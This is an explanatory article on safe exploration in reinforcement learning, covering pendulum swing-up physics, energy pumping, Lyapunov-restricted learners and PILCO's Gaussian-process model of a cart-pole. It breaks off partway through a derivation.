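# Safe exploration when learning to control pendulums, cart-poles and helicopters with unknown dynamics

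## Learning to control a machine whose behaviour is unknown

Safe exploration is the problem of learning to control a machine by experimenting on it without wrecking it or harming anything around it. The problem arises when nobody can predict accurately enough how the machine will respond to its motors. Someone then has to run it to find out, and must choose the first controls before knowing what they will do. Work on the problem draws on both control engineering and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with trial and error. Researchers in both fields often test their methods on pendulums, carts with a pole on top, double pendulums and model helicopters.

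### The hanging pendulum

Picture a rod that hangs from a motor, with a weight at its lower end. Two numbers describe its condition at any moment, the angle θ from the hanging position and the angular velocity ω. Together they are the state. The control is the torque u, the turning force of the motor. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the control applied. For a pendulum the rule follows from textbook physics, and Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT course notes, derives an equation equivalent to this one:

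m l² (dω/dt) = u − b ω − m g l sin θ

Here m is the mass of the weight, l the length of the rod, b the friction and g the acceleration of gravity. With the motor off, the pendulum can rest in two positions. It is stable hanging down, where friction brings it back to rest after a push, but unstable upright, where the slightest push makes it fall.

A learner without this equation assumes only that the next state is an unknown function f of the present state and the control, plus random noise. Uncertainty about f is called model uncertainty, and more data will reduce it but not the noise.

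A policy is a rule that chooses the control from the state. "Apply a torque of −3ω" is a policy, but it can't achieve swing-up (bringing the hanging pendulum to upright and holding it there) because it only brakes the motion. A cost scores each state, for instance by the distance between the weight and its highest point, and a good policy keeps the total cost low. Many authors instead maximise a reward, which is equivalent to a cost with its sign changed. A trial, or episode, is one run from a starting state. A reset puts the system back in its starting state before another trial. Resetting the pendulum takes almost no effort, since it only requires switching off the motor and waiting.

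### The learning loop

Model-based reinforcement learning learns to act by fitting a model of the dynamics from trials and planning with it. In *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015) set out the steps of their method, PILCO, which starts with no knowledge of the particular machine.

The computer first sends random torques to the motor and records what happens. Suppose a one-kilogram weight on a one-metre rod without friction is at an angle of 0.10 radians, moving at 0.50 radians per second, and the motor applies 1.0 newton-metre. A tenth of a second later the angle is 0.15 and the velocity 0.48. The computer records this as one data point, in which this state and torque led to changes of +0.05 in angle and −0.02 in velocity. A few seconds of motion yield dozens of these, and the computer fits a function, called the model,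 to all of them.

The computer then plans by taking a candidate policy, chaining one-step predictions to forecast a whole trial, and adding up the predicted cost. It adjusts the policy to lower that cost and repeats until no adjustment helps. The machine stands still during planning, so none of this counts as interaction time, the seconds of operation used for learning. Finally, the computer runs the new policy on the real pendulum, adds the recording to the data, and fits the model again. The early policies usually fail, but they fail where the model was wrong, and the new data correct it there. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends alternating between learning the model and learning the policy because the policy determines which data are collected.

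The loop can also begin with a demonstration. In *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2005), a teacher, such as a human pilot, performs the task first. The computer fits a model to the teacher's recorded states and controls, finds the best policy for that model and tests it on the real system. If the policy does as well as the teacher, learning stops. Otherwise, the computer adds the data from the failed test to the rest and repeats the loop.

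A learned model of the machine is least reliable outside the data it was fitted to. Deisenroth and colleagues point out that long-term forecasts often leave the region the recordings cover, where the predictions of a single fitted curve are essentially arbitrary but are treated as certain. They instead use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function and estimates the uncertainty of its prediction at each point.

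### Two ways to use a model

PILCO is a policy search method that does its planning between trials. By the time the machine moves, the policy is a finished formula that the computer only has to evaluate.

Model-predictive control plans during the trial. At each time step the computer measures the state, plans a short way ahead, carries out only the first control of the plan, and then plans again from the machine's new state. *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017) describes this scheme as compensating well for errors in the model. Each plan starts from a fresh measurement, so a small error in one prediction does not build up over the whole run. Planning at decision time also lets the same model be used for any number of tasks, as Murphy notes, but it is much slower than evaluating a ready-made policy, and the computer has little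 time to choose a control when the machine is falling.

A controller can combine calculations made before a flight with planning during it. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) estimated in advance the control cost remaining at each moment of a manoeuvre. In flight, a model-predictive controller planned only a short stretch ahead and used the stored estimate for the rest of the manoeuvre.

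### Cart-pole, double pendulum, helicopter

The cart-pole is a cart on a straight track with a pole hinged to it. UCSB's *Cart-pole system* (2010), a course handout, describes two ways for the system to move, the position of the cart and the angle of the pole, and one force, which acts on the cart. The system is therefore underactuated, meaning that it has fewer motors than ways to move, and a controller can steer the pole only by moving the cart. Failure usually means that the pole drops or the cart runs out of track. In the swing-up task, dropping the pole is hardly a failure, since the pole then hangs where the next trial would begin, but hitting the end of the track at speed is more serious.

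A double pendulum has a second rod hanging from the end of the first. In the version called the acrobot, the only motor is at the joint between the rods, and the first rod swings freely from its pivot. Tedrake (2009) writes that the controller must exploit the coupling between the joint with a motor and the joint without one to get both rods upright. Other versions have motors at both joints. Falling does little harm here too, although a fast-swinging double pendulum can put a heavy load on its joints.

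A helicopter is harder to control in nearly every respect, and failure means a crash. Its state consists of twelve numbers that describe its position, orientation, velocity and angular velocity. Abbeel and colleagues list four controls: two tilt the aircraft forwards or sideways, one sets the rate of turn about the vertical axis, and one changes the upward thrust by changing the pitch of the main rotor blades. The helicopter too is underactuated, because it has to tilt its thrust to travel sideways. No textbook model accurately predicts its dynamics from its dimensions and specifications, so at least part of the model has to come from flight data. The air that the rotor stirs up also changes how the helicopter responds, and is hard to measure.

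### Where random exploration does harm

Random torques make a hanging pendulum jiggle. The pendulum starts at a stable resting position, friction drains its energy, and with a modest motor and a sturdy frame it can withstand any motion the torques cause. A helicopter in flight has none of these advantages, so random controls will tip it over, and it won't settle on its own.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning fits the pendulum better than the helicopter. Liaw and Plaut (2025) observe in *Learning When Not to Learn* that the standard guarantees typically assume either that the environment resets after every episode or that the learner can get from any state to any other. Moldovan's Berkeley thesis, *Safety, Risk Awareness and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, objects that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration took place.

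Deliberate exploration can be worse than random exploration. Abbeel and Ng discuss E3, an algorithm that steers a system towards the states its model predicts badly until the model is good in every state the system can reach. Later variants get a similar effect through optimism, planning as if the most favourable plausible dynamics were true. For a helicopter, the badly predicted states include the ones that end in a crash. Abbeel and Ng's first crash happened while a human pilot was exploring the aircraft's limits by moving the sticks through their extreme ranges, and the strain broke up the rotor head in mid-air.

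*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) notes that a failure, besides causing damage and requiring a slow reset, often gives little indication of which way to change the policy.

### Three meanings of "safe exploration"

Researchers use the phrase "safe exploration" for quite different achievements. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) presents a negative result about exploration in dangerous environments and urges the field to define what it is trying to achieve.

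Some methods succeed in learning from few trials. Deisenroth and colleagues complain that many others need thousands, even on problems with few state variables and fairly benign dynamics. A method that needs only a handful causes much less wear and gives the machine fewer chances to break. But needing few trials does not prevent a crash on the first one, and a single crash can destroy a helicopter.

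Other work aims for few failures. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a neural network to estimate the probability that an action will lead to failure, and uses the estimate to restrict the policy. The paper proves that the probability of failure stays bounded during training. Some failures still occurred in experiments with the permitted level set to zero, mainly because the network's estimates were poor early on. Similarly, Heim and colleagues' measure guarantees safety only after the computer has learned it, and only reduces failures before then.

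The most demanding aim is **no failure with high probability** over the whole of learning. A high probability of safety in each trial is not enough, because a hundred independent trials that each have a 99 per cent chance of going well will all go well only about 37 per cent of the time. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) pursue such a guarantee through pessimism, which means allowing only plans that stay safe under all plausible dynamics. Their method draws many candidate models that fit the data and accepts a policy only if it meets the safety limit in all of them.

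Even then, the definition of failure matters. Vignola and colleagues limit the expected cost of an episode, averaged over random noise, so an unlucky episode can exceed the limit without breaking the guarantee. A stricter rule keeps the machine within its limits at every instant. This requires checking more than its current position, because a cart can be well inside its track but already moving too fast to stop in time. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines safety through sets of states that the system need never leave.

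### Why the first action needs prior knowledge

A learner cannot use trials to guarantee that its first trial will be safe. Liaw and Plaut illustrate the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one of two actions is unboundedly good, the other is unboundedly bad, and the learner can only guess which is which because nothing distinguishes them.

Letting the learner refuse to act does not remove the difficulty. In Liaw and Plaut's model, refusing always earns zero, while acting earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. They assume that acting earns a positive reward in one familiar situation, and that the reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance from that situation. Suppose the learner faces T rounds, all at distance T from the familiar situation. Acting could earn 1 in every round or 1 − LT in every round, and both fit the assumptions equally well. A learner that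 acts even once risks losing LT − 1, while one that never acts may forgo a total reward of T. So no algorithm can guarantee that its shortfall grows more slowly than T.

Refusing to act is also unsafe on some machines. Zero torque is safe for a pendulum hanging at rest, but an upright pendulum falls over if the motor stops, and a hovering helicopter has no neutral control. For these machines, someone has to supply a working policy as the safe fallback.

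Vignola and colleagues state that no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions about the dynamics. They assume a rough model with a known error bound, and at least one policy that is safe, with some margin, for every machine within that bound. The rough model might come from a simulator or old recordings. A mentor can also supply the missing knowledge, but Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in general an algorithm must either consult the mentor constantly or face near-certain catastrophe. They avoid this result only when the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn.

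Good prior knowledge can also speed up learning. Schoellig and colleagues trained a cart-pole controller with and without a safety filter, software that changes a proposed control as little as possible whenever it would break a limit. The filtered learner kept the cart within its permitted stretch of track and reached high scores after fewer interactions. However, such a filter usually tests a proposed control by predicting where it would take the system, which requires a model of the dynamics. Poor prior knowledge leads to failures. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) aims for zero mistakes, and most of those that still occurred came from regions where the safety policy had been trained too little beforehand.

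### The robot helicopter in AI safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the problem to the AI safety literature under the name "safe exploration", as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion of AI risk "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground it in real machine learning research.

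Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot helicopter with a fixed rule for avoiding crashes. If the helicopter gets too low, the rule overrides the learned policy and makes the aircraft climb. The example is hypothetical, and they report no experiment with it. The override relies on prior knowledge that the ground is the danger and that climbing is the remedy. They think this approach works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. They doubt that anyone could write such a rule for every possible failure of a system that runs a power grid.

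They also sketch more flexible protections. A quadcopter high above the ground can explore freely, because a human or another policy would have time to rescue it. A learner with a trusted policy and a model may even dive towards the ground, as long as the trusted policy can still pull out of the dive in time.

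## A pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it

A motor's torque limit is the largest turning force it can apply, and it determines how hard it is to swing a pendulum up. Gravity pulls hardest against the motor when the rod is horizontal. A motor that can overcome this pull can raise the rod upright as slowly as the operator likes. A weaker motor stalls partway up and has to swing the pendulum back and forth to get it higher.

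Gymnasium's *Pendulum*, a standard test problem from a software library for reinforcement learning, has such a weak motor. It simulates a uniform rod with a length of 1 metre and a mass of 1 kilogram, sets g to 10 and limits the torque to 2 newton-metres. At horizontal, gravity pulls with 5 newton-metres. With θ again standing for the angle from the hanging position, the simulated rod obeys

(1/3) dω/dt = u − 5 sin θ

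Suppose a learner always chooses the torque that brings the rod closer to upright. It pushes the hanging rod to one side with the full 2 newton-metres. Given a little friction, the rod settles 24 degrees from the hanging position, where gravity pulls it back with the same torque. To get higher, the learner has to let the rod swing back through the lowest point, which is farthest from the goal, and use the speed to climb the other side.

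The reward in Gymnasium penalises this detour. At each time step it subtracts the square of the angle from upright, a tenth of the square of the angular velocity, and a tiny term for torque. The penalty is about 9.9 per step when the pendulum hangs still, and 2.5 more when it passes the same point at 5 radians per second. A planner therefore has to forecast far enough ahead to include the later gain. One small swing from side to side takes about 0.8 seconds, or 16 of the simulator's time steps.

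### Energy pumping

Energy explains why swinging helps. Let J be the rod's moment of inertia (its resistance to changes in its rotation) and G the gravity torque at horizontal. The energy of the pendulum is

E = ½ J ω² + G (1 − cos θ)

where the first term is the energy of motion and the second the energy of height. Hanging at rest, the pendulum has no energy, and at rest upright it has 2G. Without friction the equation of motion is J dω/dt = u − G sin θ. Differentiating E with respect to time and inserting this equation gives

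dE/dt = ω (J dω/dt + G sin θ) = ω (u − G sin θ + G sin θ) = u ω

Gravity doesn't change the pendulum's total energy, because it only exchanges height for speed. The motor changes the energy at a rate equal to the torque u times the angular velocity ω. It adds energy when it pushes in the direction the rod is moving and removes energy when it pushes the other way. Energy pumping means swinging the pendulum back and forth with the motor always pushing in the direction of motion. With a friction coefficient b, the rate becomes uω − bω², so pumping stops adding energy once the speed reaches u/b.

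A motor that pushes at full torque throughout a swing adds energy equal to the torque times the angle travelled, in radians. Wide swings therefore gain more energy than narrow ones, and progress is slowest at the start. A rod at rest gains no energy, and the rule "push along the motion" does not define a torque for it, so someone has to choose the direction of the first push.

### Three swings to the top

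Start with the Gymnasium rod hanging at rest and push one way with the full 2 newton-metres. The rod stops where all the energy from the motor has turned into height:

2 θ = 5 (1 − cos θ)

The solution is 0.85 radians, or 49 degrees. The rod now has 1.7 joules, and upright requires 10. The motor reverses at this moment and pushes the rod down and up the other side. The swing covers 0.85 radians on the way down and a new angle θ on the way up, so that

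1.7 + 2 (0.85 + θ) = 5 (1 − cos θ)

This puts the next stop at 2.13 radians, or 122 degrees, where the rod has 7.7 joules. The third swing goes over the top. If the motor pushed all the way down again, the rod would reach the lowest point with 11.9 joules, more than it needs to reach the top, and a speed of 8.5 radians per second. The simulator prevents this by capping the speed at 8 radians per second.

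To reach the top on its last rise, the rod needs 7.7 radians per second at the lowest point if the motor is off, but only about 5.0 if the motor pushes at full torque the whole way. The critical angle is then 156 degrees, where the pull of gravity has fallen back to 2 newton-metres. Beyond this angle the motor is stronger than gravity, so a rod that passes it with any speed left will reach the top. The rod still speeds up slightly just after the lowest point and peaks near 5.2 radians per second. A pendulum that must stay below 6 radians per second can therefore still swing up, provided the motor works during the last rise.

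On its second swing, the pendulum passes the lowest point at 4.5 radians per second, which is too slow to reach the top. Raising the torque limit by only 6 per cent, to 2.12 newton-metres, would take it over the top one swing sooner.

A motor too weak to hold the rod horizontal can sometimes still lift it upright in a single push, without swinging it back and forth. For this to work, u θ must exceed 5 (1 − cos θ) at every angle up to upright. The condition is strictest at 134 degrees, where it requires a torque of 3.6 newton-metres, about 0.725 of the gravity torque at horizontal. The rod gains enough speed lower down to carry it through the angles where gravity is stronger than the motor.

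### When the motor moves the pivot

In many laboratory pendulums, the rod swings freely and a motor moves the pivot sideways, as in the cart-pole. Åström and Furuta (1996), in *Swinging Up a Pendulum by Energy Control*, worked out how many swings such a pendulum needs to reach upright. When the pivot has acceleration a, the pendulum's energy changes at a rate proportional to a ω cos θ, where ω is the rod's angular velocity and θ is its angle from vertical. Accelerating the pivot therefore does not change the energy when the rod is horizontal or reversing direction.

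Åström and Furuta's control law accelerates the pivot as hard as possible in the direction that adds energy, and stops when the energy equals that of the upright position. The rod then coasts to the top, where a separate controller catches it. If the energy is too high, the same formula reverses the acceleration to remove energy. When the pendulum hangs at rest, the formula gives zero acceleration and the pendulum would never start moving, so they specify a direction.

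The number of swings depends only on the ratio n of the greatest pivot acceleration to the acceleration of gravity. To an observer moving with the pivot, gravity appears to pull at an angle of arctan n from the vertical during a steady sideways acceleration. The rod swings symmetrically about this tilted direction, so each reversal of the pivot widens the swing by twice the tilt. For n = 0.25, the tilt is 14 degrees, each reversal adds 28 degrees, and the pendulum needs five swings.

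Åström and Furuta calculate that one swing is enough if the pivot can accelerate at 4/3 of gravity. The required acceleration falls to 0.577 of gravity for two swings, 0.388 for three and 0.128 for ten. Above twice gravity, the pivot doesn't have to reverse, because the rod gains enough energy to swing upright before it reaches horizontal.

Åström and Furuta also compare energy control with the fastest possible swing-up. The fastest policy adds more energy than the pendulum needs and removes the surplus just before the top. With a pivot that can accelerate at five times gravity, the energy gained peaks at three times the amount needed. A small error in the model or the timing then leaves a large surplus or deficit at the top. They recommend aiming for 10 to 20 per cent too much energy and catching the pendulum near upright, which tolerates modelling errors well. The fastest policy's sensitivity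 to errors is a strong reason for a learner with a rough model not to aim for the shortest time, and more so the stronger the motor is.

### A robot arm that watched a human

Atkeson's *Nonparametric Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a robot that learned a swing-up of this kind. A hydraulic arm with seven joints held the hinge of a pendulum in its hand, and cameras recorded the motion. A human first swung up a pendulum by moving a hand horizontally, and the robot copied the hand's path. The robot's pendulum did not get even halfway to upright and then oscillated about the hanging position, because the task's dynamics were different for the robot than for the human.

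The computer then fitted a model to the data from the failed attempt and planned a new hand movement, with the human's motion as the starting point. The second trial lifted the pendulum a little higher and the third succeeded. The model was a general function, with no physics built in, that predicted the pendulum's next angular velocity from its angle, its angular velocity and the position, velocity and acceleration of the hand. Fitting soon showed that the position and velocity of the hand hardly mattered. This agrees with the equation that Åström and Furuta use, which includes the pivot's acceleration but not its position or velocity.

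Planning with such a young model caused trouble. A planner looks for the cheapest path, and wherever the model wrongly promises a cheap one, the planner takes it. Atkeson concludes that planners amplify modelling errors. His remedy lets the plan disagree with the model at a price. The planner minimises

Σ [ C(xₖ, uₖ) + λ |xₖ₊₁ − f(xₖ, uₖ)|² ]

where C is the cost of step k, x the state and f the learned model. The second term charges the plan for every departure from the model's prediction. With λ at zero the model had no influence and learning failed. With λ too high the planner had to obey a bad model, and planning failed. Any value between 100 and 100,000 worked about equally well.

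*Robot learning from demonstration* (1997), by Atkeson and Schaal, concludes that copying the demonstrated motion is not enough for swing-up, but that planning with a learned model and a learned reward supports rapid learning. Schaal (1997) found more generally that in nonlinear problems a demonstration significantly sped up only model-based learning. A demonstration of swing-up shows the learner that the pendulum has to move away from the goal first, which random trials with a weak motor rarely reveal, but it doesn't show how hard the learner's own motor has to push.

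### What a weak motor does to random exploration

A torque limit protects a pendulum while an algorithm learns to control it. With a limit of 2 newton-metres, no constant torque can swing the Gymnasium rod more than 49 degrees from its hanging position. Torques that change at random do less, because they oppose the motion about as often as they assist it. If the computer draws a new torque uniformly between −2 and 2 newton-metres at each time step, the rod gains 0.005 joules per step on average, or about 1 joule over a 200-step episode. That is enough to swing it 37 degrees from hanging. The average gain grows with the square of the limit, so a 5 newton-metre motor would add about 6 joules per episode.

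The same limit makes the pendulum very unlikely to reach upright by accident. Raising the rod upright takes 10 joules, and the chance that random torques supply that much energy in one episode is well below one in a thousand. The recordings then cover only the lower part of the circle, so a model fitted to them must extrapolate to predict what happens near the top. Gymnasium avoids this by starting each episode at a random angle, so some episodes begin near upright. On a real pendulum, someone would have to lift the rod there before each trial.

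The torque limit also protects the machine only partly, because it bounds the force at each moment and the rate at which energy can build up, but not the total energy. A rod that has gone over the top and keeps turning under a constant torque of 2 newton-metres gains another 12.6 joules with every turn until friction balances the motor. A random policy almost never keeps the rod turning like this, but a partly trained one can.

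Such half-learned policies appeared in Doya's (2000) simulations in *Reinforcement Learning In Continuous Time and Space*. The pendulum's torque limit was 5, just over half the gravity torque of 9.8, which was enough to take it over the top on the second swing. Trials began at random angles and lasted 20 seconds, and the reward was the height of the tip. Learning sometimes got stuck in endless rotation, which repeatedly brings the tip past the top. Doya therefore ended the trial with a penalty once the pendulum had turned more than two and a half times from upright, though a real machine would have had to withstand those turns first.

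Doya measured learning speed by the number of trials before ten successes. A trial was a success if the rod was within 45 degrees of upright for more than 10 seconds. One of his methods, the actor-critic, uses no model. It learns a value function, an estimate of the future reward from each state, and adjusts the policy by trying random variations. Another method calculates the torque from the slope of the value function and a model of how torque changes the motion. The actor-critic needed several times as many trials as this second method, which learned fastest with an exact model and somewhat more slowly when it had to learn the model during the trials.

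The form of the reward also affected learning. In one test the rod always started hanging, the policy contained no random noise, and the reward was 1 within 45 degrees of upright and 0 elsewhere. No run succeeded. Doya then subtracted 1 from the reward, making it 0 near upright and −1 elsewhere, and the learner did better. All values start at zero, which is optimistic under the second reward. The values of visited states fall towards −1, so the policy moves towards untried states, whose values are higher. A large penalty on torque slowed learning because the learner pushed too weakly in the early trials.

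### Allowing only actions that raise the energy

*Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002) removes the risk from exploration by letting the learner choose only among controllers that add energy, so every choice, even a random one, brings the pendulum closer to success. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose steady fall (or rise) proves that a system reaches its goal. Aleksandr Lyapunov developed the idea in the late nineteenth century to study stability.

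For the pendulum, the quantity is the missing energy, L = 2G − E, which is positive as long as the pendulum has less energy than it needs. If every permitted action lowers L by at least a fixed amount Δ, whatever the state, the number of actions needed is at most the initial L divided by Δ, rounded up. For example, if 10 joules are missing and each action adds at least half a joule, 20 actions are enough. This holds however the learner chooses among the permitted actions, even at random.

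Finding a Δ that holds in every state takes some care, because energy grows at the rate uω and a rod that barely moves gains almost none. The rod may linger near an angle where the motor exactly balances gravity. Perkins and Barto therefore halve the torque near such angles at low speed. The rod then always accelerates away, and any full second of control adds at least a fixed amount of energy.

Their learner had two such controllers, one with the full torque limit and one with half of it, and chose between them once a second. When the energy reached that of the upright position, the motor stopped and the rod coasted up. This also guarantees safety, because the energy never exceeds the upright value and the rod can't reach a dangerous speed. In their units the gravity torque is 1 and the torque limit is 0.225, so the motor is weaker than Gymnasium's. The pendulum needs at least four swings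 to get upright from the hanging position.

Perkins and Barto compared this learner with three others that had less prior knowledge built in:

- One could also choose a constant torque to the left or right, which may add or remove energy.
- Another had only the constant torques, but the motor still stopped at the right energy.
- The last had the constant torques and a balancing controller that works near upright, and nothing stopped the motor at the right energy.

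All four used the same learning algorithm and took a random action 10 per cent of the time while learning. Each had 25 runs of 20,000 learning trials from the hanging position. A test trial without random actions followed every learning trial. A trial that lasted 900 time steps ended as a failure.

| Permitted actions | First ten test trials that reached upright | Mean time, first ten test trials | Longest learning trial | Mean time, last 1,000 test trials |
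|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-raising only | 100% | 25.4 s | 34.6 s | 21.0 s |
| Energy-raising and constant torques | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 80.9 s | 19.8 s |
| Constant torques, motor stops at the right energy | 82.4% | 222 s | 171 s | 19.5 s |
| Constant torques and balancing controller | 50.4% | 584 s | time ran out | 18.7 s |

The learner restricted to energy-raising controllers reached the top in every trial, taking at most 35.2 seconds. The learner that had other options as well reached the top in every learning trial because it occasionally chose the energy-raising controllers at random. In test trials, which had no random choices, its policy sometimes repeated a useless action until time ran out. Guaranteeing that the pendulum would reach the top therefore required limiting the learner to energy-raising controllers.

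The torque limit does not by itself limit the pendulum's speed. Perkins and Barto had to cap the speed artificially because the worst learners sometimes found policies that drove it towards infinity. In the first ten learning trials, the least restricted learner reached the goal in 88.4 per cent of its attempts, but the mean trial took 317 seconds. A real motor and bearing would have run for more than ten times as long as under the restricted learner.

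In the long run the restriction leads to a slower policy. After 20,000 trials the restricted learner needed 21.0 seconds, about 12 per cent longer than the 18.7 seconds of the least restricted one. The rod gains energy at the rate uω, so it gains little near a turning point, where it moves slowly. A fast policy therefore pushes against the motion there to turn the rod round quickly and get it back to high speed. This briefly lowers the energy, which the restriction forbids. The restricted learner could only switch to the weaker torque near the turn, which lets gravity turn the rod sooner. The least restricted learner could also keep accelerating on the last rise and brake near the top, where the others had to coast.

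Even so, the restricted learner ended up almost 4 seconds faster than its designers' own rule of pumping with the full-torque controller alone, which takes 24.8 seconds. Someone who runs a pendulum a few hundred times would probably prefer the guarantee, though the lost seconds could matter more over many thousands of runs.

The guarantee is weaker when the motion is partly random. In Perkins and Barto's version with random disturbances to the angle, the learner had to keep the pendulum within about 30 degrees of upright for as much of 999 seconds as possible. No controller could hold it there forever. They supplied controllers that add energy when the pendulum has too little and brake when it has too much, so the learner chose only the torque near upright. This learner spent 523 seconds away from upright in its first learning trial, compared with 848 for a learner using plain constant torques.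 By the end, the two were close in test trials, at 193 seconds for the first learner and 203 for the second.

The same method worked on a simulated arm with three joints, where the Lyapunov function was an abstract measure of distance from the target. The restriction mattered most in the worst cases. The highest cost in a single test trial was about 245,000 for the unrestricted learner and about 2,400 for the restricted one. At the end of learning, the unrestricted learner again had the lower mean cost, 284 against 320.

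### What the designer has to know

Perkins and Barto assume that the designer knows the dynamics. They admit that the learner then doesn't need to practise on the real machine, because it can learn in simulation, where failures do no harm. Their experiments therefore show that a guarantee can hold while a learner explores, but not that it can hold when the dynamics are unknown.

For the pendulum, though, much of the method needs little knowledge of the dynamics. The rate uω contains neither the mass nor the length of the rod, so to add energy the controller only has to measure which way the rod is moving and apply torque with the sign that pushes that way. To stop at the right energy, the designer must also know the rod's length, how its mass is distributed along it and the strength of gravity. The total mass cancels out because it multiplies both the rod's energy and the energy it needs.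 The angles at which the motor balances gravity also depend on the mass. The guarantee can fail if friction removes energy faster than the motor adds it.

Other machines rarely have such a convenient quantity. Perkins and Barto say that finding a Lyapunov function may not be easy, and that their approach suits tasks of reaching a state, staying near it or following a path. For machines with unknown dynamics, they propose looking for one function that works for a whole class of possible dynamics, which would keep the learner safe whichever of those dynamics the machine has. They call this a conjecture and report no experiment on it. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, later applied Lyapunov functions to a more general problem, in which a learner maximises its reward while meeting separate safety constraints during and after training.

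## A cart and pole learned from random pushes

Perkins and Barto's method relies on known equations to keep a pendulum safe, whereas PILCO (probabilistic inference for learning control) starts without any. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) used PILCO to swing up and balance a real cart-pole after 17.5 seconds of interaction. Deisenroth and colleagues later tested in simulation how reliably PILCO learns and which parts of the method matter.

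### The cart, the pole and the first trial

The simulated cart and pole each have a mass of half a kilogram, and the pole is half a metre long. The motor can push the cart along its track with up to 10 newtons in either direction, and the computer chooses a new force every tenth of a second. Each 2.5-second trial starts with the pole hanging down and the cart in the middle of the track, and the goal is to balance the pole upright above the same spot. Deisenroth and colleagues used only one fact about the machine, the length of the pole, from which they chose the time step and the scale of the cost function.

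During the first trial, the computer applies random forces and records 25 data points. Each data point contains the state (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity), the force applied, and how the state changed over the next tenth of a second.

Random forces are riskier for a cart than for a hanging pendulum, because gravity pulls the pendulum back towards its resting position but nothing pulls the cart back to the middle of the track. If the computer draws every force uniformly from the permitted range, the cart typically finishes the trial almost 4 metres from where it started. This does no harm in the simulation, which has no buffers at the ends of the track, but on a laboratory track two metres long the cart would usually hit a buffer.

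### Predicting with a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process predicts what will happen at a new point from what happened at similar recorded points. A point here is a state together with a force. PILCO measures the similarity of two points a and b with the function

k(a, b) = s² exp(−½ Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / ℓᵢ²)

The length-scale ℓᵢ sets how far two points can differ in quantity i before the outcome at one gives little information about the outcome at the other. The number s is the typical size of a change before there are any data. The computer fits a separate Gaussian process to each of the four state variables, choosing the length-scales, s and noise level that make the recorded changes most probable.

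Let y be the list of recorded changes in one of these variables. The prediction at a new point is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with

mean = k*ᵀ (K + σ² I)⁻¹ y

variance = s² − k*ᵀ (K + σ² I)⁻¹ k*

Here k* lists the similarities between the new point and the recorded ones, K is the table of similarities among the recorded points, σ² is the variance of the random noise and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the recorded changes, with points similar to the new one generally counting most. The variance starts at s² and falls near recorded points. Its formula does not contain y, so once the length-scales are fixed, the uncertainty in a region depends only on where the data lie.

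If the model has a single noise-free recording, in which the change was 0.05, it predicts 0.05 at that point with no uncertainty. One length-scale away, it predicts 0.03 with a standard deviation of 80 per cent of s. Three length-scales away, the prediction is practically zero and the standard deviation is back to s. Far from its data, the model therefore predicts that the state will stay as it is, with a large variance that shows this is a guess.

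### Forecasting a whole trial

To forecast a trial, the computer chains 25 one-step predictions. The result of the first step is uncertain, so the second step has to start from a spread of possible states. PILCO describes this spread by a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The Gaussian process distorts the bell curve into a shape that has no simple formula. PILCO calculates the exact mean and variance of that shape and continues with the bell curve that has the same mean and variance, a technique known as moment matching. With Δ for the predicted change, the next state has

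μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + μ_Δ

Σₜ₊₁ = Σₜ + Σ_Δ + cov[xₜ, Δₜ] + cov[Δₜ, xₜ]

The covariance Σ_Δ comes from the model's uncertainty about the change from any given state and from the variation in its mean prediction across possible states. The last two terms describe how the change depends on the state. If the policy pushes the cart left whenever it is too far right, these terms are negative and reduce the spread, so the forecast accounts for the policy's corrections.

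Deisenroth and colleagues also tried an approximation that replaces the model's curved mean prediction with a straight line around the current state. It ran five to ten times faster, but only about 83 per cent of the resulting policies worked, compared with about 95 per cent for moment matching. The straight-line approximation often makes the spread of predictions too narrow, and this overconfidence gets worse when predictions are chained.

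Moment matching uses a single bell curve, which cannot describe a pole that may fall left or right. The curve peaks in between, where the pole is least likely to be, so forecasts early in learning can be poor. Later policies tend to bring all the possible motions close together, and a bell curve describes these well.

PILCO also treats the model's errors as independent from step to step, although a wrong model usually errs in the same direction for several steps in a row. If a model's position estimate is off by 0.01 metres in the same direction at each of 25 steps, the errors add up to 0.25 metres. Independent errors would largely cancel, leaving a typical error of 0.05 metres. Deisenroth and colleagues acknowledge that PILCO can underestimate uncertainty as a result, though they add that moment matching is usually conservative. The difference may not matter much for swinging up a pole,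 but it matters a great deal to anyone using the forecast to decide whether the cart will hit something.

### Improving the policy

The policy is a weighted sum of 50 bell-shaped functions of the state. Its 305 adjustable parameters set the positions, widths and heights of the bells. Another function squashes the output to between −10 and 10 newtons, so the planned force never exceeds what the motor can deliver.

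The total expected cost J is the sum of the expected costs Eₜ of all the time steps. Since every step of the forecast is a formula, the computer can differentiate it with respect to the policy parameters θ by the chain rule:

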